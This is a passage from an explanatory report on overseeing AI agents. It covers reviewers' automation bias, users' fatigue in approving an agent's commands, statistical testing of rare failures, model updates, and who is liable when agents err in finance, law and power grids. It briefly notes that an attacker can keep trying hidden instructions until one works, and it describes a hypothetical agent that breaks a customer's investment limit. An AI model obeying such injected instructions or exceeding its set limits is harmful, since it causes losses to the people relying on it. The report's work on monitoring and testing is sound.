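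Other studies found weaker effects. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers seven studies in which experts did tasks from their own work. Four found no automation bias, and the other three found much less than studies of people with no stake in the task. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found no detectable difference in notes between doctors who had the chatbot's help and doctors who did not. That is evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show that the doctors would have caught a wrong assessment.

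The size of the effect therefore varies with the setting. In the trials with planted errors, the AI was also wrong far more often than a good agent would be. Reviewers of a better agent would face fewer errors, but they might stop expecting any.

### How people approve agents' actions

The most detailed usage data concern Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not show how many of them users read. But 62% of users have at least once used a mode that skips the requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

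Anthropic also tested how well people review the requests. An outside firm recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request, and 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check that uses a model to classify each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

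The company published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, so developers at work might be more careful. The automated check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those, or about 5%, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. The commands that the software missed seem to have been harder for people to recognise too.

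Users reject plans much more often, 39% of the time. A plan describes the whole approach in one place, so there is more to object to. Some of these rejections must reflect taste rather than safety concerns, but they show that users are reading the plans.

### Too many decisions, or too much to read

On DX Terminal Pro, 3,505 agents each made 12 to 15 decisions an hour, or between 42,000 and 53,000 in total with every agent running. If a reviewer needed 30 seconds for each decision, the platform would need 350 to 440 people reviewing without a break. The actual average was about 15,000 decisions an hour, probably because many accounts were not active throughout, and reviewing those would still have required about 125 people.

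The agents took an average of roughly four actions per account per day, so a single customer could probably approve each trade. Some approvals would be delayed until she woke up, and the price might have moved by then. She would still not see the agent's hundreds of daily decisions to wait, any of which could be a mistake.

A broker supervising all the accounts can only approve rules in advance, such as a cap on position size, and review the exceptions that software flags. Those exceptions have to be rare, because if the software flagged 1% of 42,000 decisions an hour and each took two minutes to review, the broker would need 14 reviewers working at all times.

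Legal work has far fewer decisions, but each takes much longer to check. Suppose an agent writes a memo in half an hour, and a lawyer needs four minutes to check each of its 60 important points against the client's documents, or four hours in total. In an eight-hour day the agent could write 16 memos, which eight lawyers would need a full day to check. If one lawyer had to approve them all that day, she would have 30 seconds per point.

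Hurried review may make errors larger rather than more common. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined 560 AI-assisted assessments by pathology experts. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of them, or about 7%, while correct advice fixed 29 mistakes. Time pressure did not change this rate, but it left the experts' estimates further from the truth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels and were less likely to correct a mistake when doing so took extra work. A lawyer who can accept a clause with one click but has to write any replacement herself has the same incentive to leave mistakes in place.

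### Whether a person and an agent do better together

If people catch so little, a firm might ask why it should keep them in the process. Some medical evidence supports that doubt. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 doctors, some of whom had access to GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors with access had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without, and that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access. In later trials summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors with AI did better than doctors with conventional resources but did not reliably beat the AI alone.

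By the counts that Chanda and colleagues published, the doctors were right at first in 521 of 736 decisions. The assistant was right in 171 of the 215 cases the doctors got wrong, and wrong in 48 of the 521 they got right.

| Who answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 70.8% |
| Assistant alone | 87.5% |
| Doctors after seeing the assistant's answer | 82.6% |
| Doctors and assistant, if they always chose the right one of their two answers | 94.0% |

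The doctors would have scored about five points higher by accepting every answer from the assistant. But at least one of them was right in 94% of cases, so the doctor and assistant together could have done better than either alone by choosing the right answer when they disagreed. The case for keeping a person involved therefore depends on people and models making different mistakes, and on having some way to tell whose answer to accept.

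These tests probably understate what people can add, because the doctor and the model read the same written question. At work, the person often knows things the model doesn't. A lawyer may have heard that the client plans to sell the business next year, and an operator can ask the crew whether a line is still in service. A reviewer who brings in such facts is likely to be more useful than one who rereads the agent's reasoning.

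### Testing reviewers and helping them

A firm can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some in the work they check, as in the Claude Code test. It adds known mistakes to some drafts, records which ones the reviewers catch, and removes the rest before anything leaves the firm. It can also delete a correct paragraph to test whether reviewers notice omissions. The Claude Code test changed only the text on the screen, so approving the dangerous command did no harm.

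Planted errors also help to estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose reviewers catch 15 of 25 planted errors, or 60%, and find 12 real errors in the same batch. If the real errors are equally hard to spot, the batch contained about 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20, so about eight remain. With only 25 planted errors, the catch rate is uncertain by almost 20 percentage points either way, so anywhere from about three to 17 real errors could remain. If the planted errors were easier to spot than the real ones, this method underestimates how many remain.

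Sampling finds errors that reviewers don't see. Someone who has not read the agent's draft redoes a random selection of approved work, and the firm compares the two versions. This can reveal omissions and show how many errors get through review. But it is expensive, and a firm that redoes 5% of its documents leaves any errors in the other 95% uncorrected. Sampling is therefore better for deciding how much review a type of work needs than for protecting a particular client.

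Firms can also require reviewers to record their own answer before they see the agent's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that this reduces over-reliance. Some over-reliance can remain, since the dermatologists and pathologists both recorded their own judgements first and still abandoned some correct ones. The record also lets the firm see when a reviewer switched to the agent's answer and ask a second person to check those cases.

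Warning people about doubtful advice can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested such a warning with 72 doctors trained in AI, who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, averaged across three models from other families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show which part of the warning helped. The ratings may also work less well on natural errors than on planted ones, because different models often make the same mistakes.

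Asking for approval only before irreversible acts, such as filing a document or energising a power line, would give reviewers fewer requests and more time for each. The Claude Code testers became less careful as requests piled up, but even early in a session they caught only about 17% of dangerous commands. Reviewers would therefore also need better information about each request. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes one engineer who lets the agent work without asking, except when the work affects other teams.

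In finance and on the power grid, ordinary software can often determine which actions need approval based on the amount of money or the equipment involved. This is harder for contracts, because an agent can make a hundred reversible edits before it asks to send the file, and the lawyer then has to check them all at once.

### Taking over from an agent

Someone who takes over from an agent has to do its work, often at a bad moment. A trader who halts an agent still owns its positions and has to decide whether to close them while prices are falling. A lawyer who takes over the day before a deadline needs to know which documents the agent read and which it skipped.

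Takeover also requires practice, and a reliable agent removes the opportunities for it. Once the agent handles routine cases, experienced staff do them less often and new staff may never learn them. The cases that still reach a person tend to be the hardest. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees who treat models as answer engines may weaken their own reasoning, even though the models can improve their immediate performance. Much of the evidence for this is opinion and surveys, but the concern is reasonable. Because staff have the agent's help every day, an employer would not notice the loss from their usual results and would have to test them without the agent.

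The most recent figures on manual operation come from the *2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey*, which the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, published on 10 November. The institute asked 696 industrial security professionals whether their critical operations could run in manual mode, without the central control system, for more than 48 hours. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that only 15% said they were fully capable, 34% said partially, and 40% did not know. The 48-hour threshold is low, given that the facility or system was down for eight to 30 days in 31% of the ransomware incidents that respondents reported.

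The survey asked about cyberattacks, not AI. A utility that loses an AI agent usually still has its conventional control system, so more than 15% of sites could probably manage without the agent. The answers are self-assessments, and seven security vendors sponsored the survey. The 40% who did not know may be the more worrying group, since they could not promise a regulator or the public that manual operation would work. An earlier SANS survey in 2023 found that 56% of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for reduced or manual running. The two figures do not show a decline, because an organisation can have a plan without being able to sustain it for two days.

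Executives were more confident than the practitioners. In a separate, smaller survey, every security leader who answered expected production to continue if the company's ordinary IT were fully compromised, and 62% expected to rely on manual controls for a time. Yet only 58% said their drills required plant managers and frontline operators to attend (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*).

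Many sites also depend on very few people. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 68% of respondents to a SANS survey said losing one or two key people would delay or seriously endanger their response to an incident. A third were deploying AI or automation to make up for possible staff shortages. That may help from day to day, but it also makes the site dependent on the technology. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, advises operators to plan for an AI product becoming unavailable overnight and to keep the ability to work without it. Lee runs Dragos, an industrial security company that helped sponsor the SANS survey.

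Drills are the obvious remedy, but the evidence for them is limited. Among organisations that tested their resilience plans at least once a year and fully included control systems in them, 46% expected to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These are predictions rather than measured recoveries, and the difference may arise because well-run organisations hold more drills. SANS recommends yearly tests that include the operators who would run the plant by hand.

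To rehearse losing an agent, an organisation could switch it off partway through a task and have the staff on duty finish the job from the agent's records. The organisation could time how long they take to work out the true state of the system and count their mistakes. A utility should do this on a simulator first, because switching off an agent unannounced on the live grid could cause a real emergency.

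## Testing for rare failures when models keep changing

Reviewers miss enough errors that a firm also needs to know how often its agent makes serious ones. The firm can measure this by testing if such errors are common, but the rarer they are, the more trials it needs. The number soon becomes impractical, and the vendor may replace the model before the firm has finished testing it.

### The rule of three

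Suppose an agent completes 120 test tasks without a failure. An agent that fails 1% of the time would have a 30% chance of doing the same, so the clean record doesn't show that the failure rate is below 1%. To find out what it does show, statisticians look for the highest failure rate that would still produce such a record 5% of the time. An agent with failure rate p gets through n independent tasks with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives approximately:

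p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If an agent completes n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 120 tasks without a failure, the bound is 2.5%, so a law firm that relied on this test and sent out 2,000 documents a year could still be sending out 50 faulty ones.

Lowering the bound to one in 1,000 would require 3,000 tasks without a failure, or about 4,700 in total if the agent failed once. A lawyer who took four hours to check each document would need 12,000 hours, or about six working years, to check the first 3,000.

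The rule applies to whichever kind of failure the tester counts. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. If an agent makes ten formatting mistakes in 120 tasks and no catastrophic ones, the bound on its rate of catastrophic failures is still 2.5%.

### Safety targets beyond the reach of testing

Equipment that protects lives has to fail far less often than that. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels for electronic safety functions, each with a stricter limit on dangerous failures than the last. Some functions run continuously, such as keeping a turbine at a safe speed, while others act only when needed, such as shutting down a boiler when the pressure gets too high. The table applies the rule of three to the limits for both types.

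| Level | Continuous function: highest failure rate allowed | Failure-free running needed | On-demand function: highest failure rate allowed | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 34 years | 1 in 10 demands | 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million hours | 340 years | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million hours | 3,400 years | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million hours | 34,000 years | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

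Engineers can trigger a shutdown device 3,000 times on a test bench, but they cannot run a controller for the 30 million hours (about 3,400 years) that level 3 would need. Testing 1,000 copies at once would cut the time to 3.4 years. But if all the copies ran under similar conditions, the test could miss a design fault that appears only under different ones.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini's classic 1993 paper on such targets, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, showed how little a clean record predicts by itself. Under one standard model of a tester who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. To be confident about a much longer period, the tester needs either a much longer test or strong evidence from another source.

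Engineers get much of that other evidence from the design. They keep safety functions simple enough to analyse, calculate hardware failure rates from component records, and add backup channels. For software, IEC 61508 prescribes stricter development methods at higher levels instead of relying on a measured failure rate. This is a compromise, because nobody can directly confirm that the methods achieve the required rate. Engineers can at least read the program, whereas nobody can work out what a language model will do with a new input by reading its billions of learned numbers. Most of the evidence about an agent therefore has to come from trials.

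A grid operator can partly avoid this problem by applying the strict target to a protective relay that the agent cannot change, but a law firm has no comparable device to stop a bad clause.

### When test tasks differ from real ones

The rule of three assumes that the test tasks are a random sample of the work the agent will do. Even small differences between the two can matter. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 136 sets of four simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture had no steam rising from them. The questions in a set differed only in details such as names or layout, and each model answered every question six times. In one set about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. That question accounted for 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three combined. A test that included only one of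 those three would have missed the weakness.

The researchers chose questions that earlier models had failed, so models probably make fewer mistakes on simple, everyday work. About three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, an error that matters more for an agent that reads charts or grid diagrams than for one that reads contracts.

An attacker can make a low failure rate almost irrelevant by trying different hidden instructions until one works and then using it every time.

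Tests of single steps can also make long runs look more reliable than they are. If an agent gets 3,000 separate steps right, its error rate could still be as high as 0.1% per step by the rule of three. At that rate, a run of 300 steps would have a 26% chance of at least one error.

That calculation assumes that step 300 is as reliable as step 1. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers and found that failures tend to grow faster than the length of the task. In one study, web agents succeeded on 40% to 50% of short tasks but on fewer than 10% of the same tasks within a longer history. They often lost track of the goal and repeated the same actions. Coding agents in another study reread files and retried calls that had already failed. Most of these results come from models from 2025 or earlier, and current models can handle much longer tasks. But a firm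 that plans to run an agent for 300 steps still has to test it over 300 steps.

### Whether an agent succeeds every time

An agent that succeeds at a task once is more likely to succeed at it again, so running one task 20 times does not give 20 independent trials. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) measured this in *One Success Isn't Reliability* on 507 simulated business tasks, such as updating an insurance claim or giving a bank employee access to an application. Software checked the company's records after each run. An agent failed if it changed the wrong record or made an extra change, even if its final message looked correct.

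Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs. It succeeded in all 20 runs on 47.5% of tasks, and in about 36% of runs on the rest. If every run had the same independent chance of success, it would have succeeded in all 20 on only about one task in 3,500, so success depends heavily on the task. If an agent completed 120 tasks 20 times each without a failure, the firm could not treat these as 2,400 independent trials and claim an upper bound of 0.125% on the agent's failure rate. If success depended entirely on the task, the bound for new tasks would be 2.5%.

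Repeated runs show how far a firm can trust an agent on tasks it has already done. The table compares the average success rate on a single attempt with the share of tasks, or sets of questions, on which the model succeeded on every attempt.

| Test | Model | One attempt | Every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business tasks, 20 runs each (Li and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| | Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
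| | Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |
| Sets of four simple questions, four runs each (Kelly and colleagues) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

On the simple questions, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were less than seven points apart on one attempt, but 29 points apart when all 16 answers in a set had to be right. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it got right only sometimes. A test that asks each question once can't distinguish between the two. Individual volunteers working without a calculator also made mistakes, getting 90.8% of the sets' original questions right.

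One agent can solve more tasks than another but solve fewer of them consistently. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks in at least one of five runs on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with nine for Opus 5.5. A firm that can check several drafts and choose the best might prefer Opus 5.5, while a broker that acts on the first answer might prefer GPT-6 Astra.

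Inconsistency also makes it harder to tell whether an update has helped. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), an agent running on the model Luna tried to diagnose the same set of faults three times and scored 62%, 69% and 76%. A firm that tested it once before an update and once after could easily mistake a difference like this for an effect of the update. With a stronger model, Sol, the share of cases that agents solved only some of the time fell from about a third to 7% or 8%.

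### What an update does to earlier evidence

When the model changes, the count of failure-free trials has to restart at zero. The old trials can be evidence that the new version is probably similar, but they cannot rule out new faults.

Vendors released new models quickly in autumn 2026. Of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues reported on in November, 16 had come out since the researchers finished collecting questions in late July. That is about one a week from three companies. Google released four in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis.

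New versions are often better. Claude Fable 5.2 got 73.7% of the question sets right on every attempt, up from 49.7% for Fable 5.1. But a newer model can be worse at a firm's particular work. On the business tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of runs, compared with 65.4% for the older GPT-5.4. The largest drop was in car insurance, from 62.7% to 46.6%. Every model had the same instructions, so instructions written for GPT-6 Astra might have narrowed the gap. Li and colleagues also found that GPT-6 Astra was second best at completing tasks on all 20 runs, so the newer model still had an advantage on this work.

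Changing a model's settings can matter as much as switching to a new model. When Kelly and colleagues lowered the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, the share of question sets it got right every time fell from 80.5% to 63.1%. The same kind of change barely affected Gemini 4 Neon. A firm that lowers the setting to save money therefore has to retest the model it uses.

A model's reliability can also depend on its harness. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) compared six models writing engineering programs in a single pass with the same models in a harness called SimpleAgent. With the harness, all six were more likely to succeed at least once in three attempts, but only four were more likely to succeed in all three. Changes to the prompt can have large effects too. When DXRG moved one sentence about fees, its agents began to mention fees in most of their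 reasoning.

### What bank guidance on models covers

Banks have had formal guidance on testing models since 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7. The agencies wrote it for quantitative models, such as those that estimate how many borrowers will default. Validators checked whether a model's design made sense, compared its estimates with what happened, and kept monitoring it in use.

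On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced SR 11-7. It keeps the same three kinds of check, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies leave banks to choose suitable controls for these systems under their own risk management practices.

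As a result, the guidance covers a conventional model that estimates the risk of a loan, but not an agent that decides what to do with the estimate. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), a framework for its examiners. The title uses a term from a recent executive order, but the framework covers AI in general and applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. It suggests basing the strength of controls on the possible harm, since a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

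Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the framework's guidance on testing. A bank may reassess a system after a material change and monitor rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. It may also adapt its validation to systems that produce variable output or that vendors keep updating. These are the right problems to address, but the framework sets no enforceable requirements, so a bank still has to decide how many trials are enough and which updates count as material.

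State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. In September their umbrella group also published guidance for examiners inspecting AI, with questions, document lists and risk tiers, as Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. None of this bank guidance is addressed to law firms or utilities.

### Validating a model the vendor owns

A bank that buys a conventional model from a vendor may not receive the code or training data. The revised guidance allows for this, but the bank is still expected to understand the model's design and performance, compare its results with real outcomes and keep monitoring it. The same approach would make sense for an agent, but a bank may have much less to inspect.

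Goel's *Evaluating Emerging AI Systems in Financial Services* describes an April 2026 workshop of British financial firms, regulators and academics. Participants warned that a bank may be able to test only an agent's inputs and outputs if the vendor holds the record of the agent's steps. The bank then can't tell whether the agent checked a customer's balance or guessed it correctly. It also loses the evidence from design that engineers use to support safety claims, so it depends even more on the number of trials.

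More testing adds delay as well as expense, and the workshop's panel of current and former heads of model risk warned that staff may bypass validation if it takes too long. Participants also expected banks, regulators and academics to disagree most about what counts as enough evidence. Before signing a contract, a bank could at least ask the vendor for traces, advance notice of updates and a fixed period in which the old version stays available.

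### Retesting, staged release, version pinning and monitoring

Suppose a broker's agents place 5,000 trades a day. The vendor releases a new version that sells the wrong holding once in every 10,000 trades, and nobody knows about the fault.

The broker could first retest the agent on 3,000 saved situations. Any mistakes the agent made would cost customers nothing, but the test would have only a 26% chance of revealing the fault. Retesting is better at catching common problems, such as a new version that misreads a particular order format. The broker should run the old and new versions several times on the same cases to separate real changes from ordinary variation. To keep some cases out of future models' training data, it should also keep them private, as Kelly and colleagues did with about four fifths of their questions.

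In a staged release, the broker would first give the new version to only some customers. If that version handled 10% of trades for 30 days, it would place 15,000 trades. The fault would have a 78% chance of occurring at least once and would affect an average of 1.5 customers, compared with 15 if everyone had switched at once. Singapore's government also recommends rolling out agents gradually and monitoring them, according to *Agent Risk Management*, an essay on how firms can supervise agents. The broker should include different kinds of customer in the first stage, because a trial limited to small, simple accounts could miss a fault that affects options or borrowed money.

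Version pinning means asking the vendor for one specific version and refusing automatic updates. It keeps the earlier test results relevant, gives the broker time to test the replacement, and lets the broker switch back if the replacement fails. But it also keeps the old version's faults, including any weakness to prompt injection that the vendor has fixed in later versions.

Pinning also works only while the vendor keeps the version running. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). By the time Kelly and colleagues ran their final tests for a paper published in November, Google had retired it and was redirecting requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A firm could have ended up with a different model without changing its settings. The harness should therefore check which version the vendor reports and stop if it is not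 the one the firm tested.

Monitoring covers the agent's real work, including situations that no tester thought of. If all the broker's customers had the new version, the fault would occur about once every two days. The trade would settle normally, so the broker would notice the fault only if something compared each sale with the customer's instructions. Participants in the workshop that Goel describes thought one of the hardest questions was whether monitoring can detect harmful failures in time.

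Monitoring would take much longer to reveal rare faults at a firm with fewer tasks. At a law firm that sends out 20 documents a day, a one-in-10,000 fault would occur about once every two years, and the firm might not recognise it until a client was in a dispute. By then the firm would probably have changed models many times. Its trace of each document therefore has to include the model version, prompt and settings, so that the firm can find other documents that might have the same fault.

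## Legal responsibility and what regulators ask firms to show

When an agent loses a customer's money, the customer cannot sue the agent, because software is not a legal person. British and American financial regulators look first to the firm that serves the customer, even if another company built the agent. That firm may have little right to recover the money from its suppliers, or even to see the records that would explain the loss.

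### One bad trade and four parties

Suppose an investor has saved $40,000 for a house. She puts it in an account run by her broker's in-app agent and tells the agent never to invest more than 10% of it in one company. A developer built the agent for the broker, using a model from a separate provider. During a long run, the developer's harness condenses the agent's notes and leaves out the 10% limit. The agent then reads a false takeover rumour and spends $30,000 on one company's shares. The shares fall 30%, and she loses $9,000.

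If the agent had spent only the permitted $4,000, she would have lost $1,200. She can blame the other $7,800 of her loss on the agent exceeding its limit, but only if she can show that she set that limit.

The broker might reply that she authorised the agent, so the order was hers. A human manager who ignored her limit could owe her compensation, but software cannot, so she needs a claim against one of the companies. Her case would be weaker if she had only told the agent to "grow this". It would also be weaker if she had connected an outside agent of her own choice, because the broker might then have seen only an order she could afford.

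The broker's legal duties depend on whether its agent recommended the trade, carried out the customer's own choice, or managed her portfolio. The market access rule would probably not have stopped the order, since she had the money to pay for it. Another American rule, Regulation Best Interest, requires brokers to act in retail customers' best interest when recommending investments, but it does not apply when customers pick their own trades. An agent that chooses and places a trade under a standing instruction fits neither case well. It looks more like a portfolio manager, and investment advisers owe their clients a continuing duty of care and loyalty.

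The developer made the mistake that mattered most, but its contract is with the broker. The model provider is one step further removed, and it could argue that its model never received the limit. English and American courts generally make it hard for claimants to recover purely financial losses in negligence from a company they have no contract with.

The European Union's new product liability directive would do little for an investor who lost her deposit through bad trades. It covers software in products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and people can claim under it without proving negligence. But it compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, not trading losses. Someone hurt by a fault in a power plant's software would have a better claim.

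### Where the contracts leave the loss

If the broker refunds the investor, it may be unable to recover the money from the developer. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) explains that many companies still buy agents under contracts written for passive software. The supplier typically provides the product "as is" and disclaims responsibility for its accuracy. Any promise to cover third-party claims usually concerns intellectual property, such as a copyright complaint about the software. The contract often excludes lost profits and indirect losses, and limits the supplier's total liability to the fees the customer paid.

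Suppose the same fault cost 300 customers $9,000 each, or $2.7 million in total, and the broker pays the developer $400,000 a year. Even if the broker wins its claim, a cap at one year's fees would limit its recovery to about 15% of the loss. If a court treated the refunds as an excluded kind of loss, the broker would recover nothing. The developer may face the same problem when it claims against the model provider.

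The broker may also have no right to obtain the agent's logs or suspend the agent immediately, and no promise that the supplier will help with an investigation. The broker would still have to explain the trades to its customers and regulator.

A large bank can negotiate better terms, but Clifford Chance accepts that buyers of off-the-shelf tools may not be able to, and advises those buyers to limit what the agent can do. Freshfields (2026) suggests that payment firms consider sharing the risk with agent developers by contract while the rules remain uncertain. But contract terms only determine who pays after something goes wrong. A few lines of code that checked the 10% limit before each order would have stopped the trade, and would probably cost less than negotiating the contract.

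Unclear liability also affects how firms use agents. A firm that can't tell who would pay for an outside agent's mistake has good reason to ask the customer to confirm every step. That protects the firm legally, but it could produce so many approval requests that customers soon stop reading them.

### The UK holds the regulated firm responsible

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, relies mainly on rules that predate agents. It asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. In *The Mills Review* (July 2026), he found the existing framework sound but expected it to come under pressure as customers and firms hand over more decisions to AI.

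Mills uses a five-level scale based on what the human does. The top two levels match arrangements already described: an agent that prepares actions for approval, and an agent that acts within set limits while a person monitors it. The table shows what he expects at the top level.

| UK rules | What they ask of firms | Pressure when an agent acts without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers Regime | A named manager takes reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their area | The manager stays accountable but may struggle to show meaningful control |
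| Consumer Duty | The firm acts to deliver good outcomes for retail customers | Agreeing once may not amount to real consent to thousands of later decisions |
| Operational resilience | The firm plans for disruption to its important services | One model provider's failure could hit many firms at once |
| Regulatory perimeter | Firms obtain authorisation for certain activities | AI platforms outside the perimeter may become customers' main route to financial services |

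The regulatory perimeter already becomes a problem when a general-purpose assistant makes personal recommendations. About 26% of British consumers trust tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, according to Mills, and few realise that formal routes to compensation won't apply. Unlike customers of an authorised firm, users of an unauthorised tool usually cannot take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* notes that, in research the FCA commissioned alongside the review, 67% of consumers worried about a lack of protection if something went wrong.

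Firms that responded to the Mills Review wanted to know what counts as reasonable steps when an agent does most of the work. None asked for a different system of accountability. Kirk, Toms and colleagues at the law firm Skadden warn in *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* that saying a person remains in the loop is unlikely to be enough. They advise firms to document that person's role, when they can intervene and how they escalate a problem. Given how often reviewers accept wrong advice, a firm would have a stronger case if it had also measured how many errors that person catches.

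Mills found a more basic gap when customers use their own agents. Britain has no register of companies that operate agents and no standard way for a customer to delegate authority to one. An outside agent therefore has no verified identity, and a bank can't reliably tell it from an impostor. He recommends that the FCA develop standards for agents through its work on Open Finance, a plan for customers to share their financial data between firms, though he acknowledges that Open Finance may mature more slowly than AI adoption. The FCA's board decides which of his recommendations to adopt.

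On 24 November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that a regulated firm and its senior managers stay responsible whether they built the AI or bought it. The firm has to show that it understands how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and which controls would manage them, both in real time and under stress. If customers use their own agents, the firm should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do and how the customer can get help.

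A British broker therefore could not answer the house buyer's complaint by blaming the developer. The FCA would also have reason to ask why nobody had built a control to enforce a limit the customer had stated. But the expectations Albu describes set no maximum failure rate or minimum amount of testing, so the firm has to decide how much evidence is enough.

Developers may need permission too, because an agent that moves money, arranges borrowing or makes investment decisions may be carrying out a regulated activity. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports that calling the business a technology provider does not exempt it. The FCA says it can intervene against unauthorised services and will if necessary. A week later, the FCA said in a publication on good and poor practice that agents need clear limits to protect consumers, according to *FCA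 says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026).

Other regulators may also be involved in the same incident. Ashurst gives the example of a payment agent that commits fraud with personal data on a streaming service, which could involve the British regulators for finance, data protection, communications and competition. The four regulators wrote to ministers in November about personal agents. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes their complaint that engagement by companies "has not been consistently early or open".

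### The US has warnings but few answers on liability

FINRA's warning that agents may act beyond what their users intended closely matches the house buyer's trade. In the same oversight report, FINRA suggested that brokers consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to put a human in the loop, and how to track the agent's actions and decisions and restrict its behaviour. These controls are sensible, but the report creates no new legal requirements. FINRA also oversees only brokers, so it would have no authority over a developer that sells an agent directly to investors, though the SEC or a state regulator might treat the service as investment advice.

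In June 2026 Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked SEC chairman Paul Atkins for the agency's view of agents that trade or give advice. They wrote that agentic trading by retail brokers raised questions about investor protection, brokers' responsibilities and "the accountability of AI developers", according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reported that the questions followed Robinhood's launch of AI trading tools.

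The SEC's later plans were more general. Its summer rulemaking agenda included possible changes to the records brokers must keep, according to Law360's *SEC's 2026 Agenda Eyes Exec Comp, Recordkeeping Reforms*. It also planned a public roundtable for 9 November on machine-readable data and "Super Intelligence", the term American agencies now use for AI. According to AiSeek's *SEC sets November 9 roundtable on machine-readable data and Super Intelligence* (2026), the aim was to gather views that might inform future action. Neither plan would settle who pays for an agent's unauthorised trade. New record-keeping rules could still help investors, because a customer who can't prove what she told her agent has little chance of recovering anything.

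### Power grids and nuclear plants

The EU's AI Act has more specific requirements, but it treats the three sectors differently. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water, but not AI that trades for investors or drafts for law firms.

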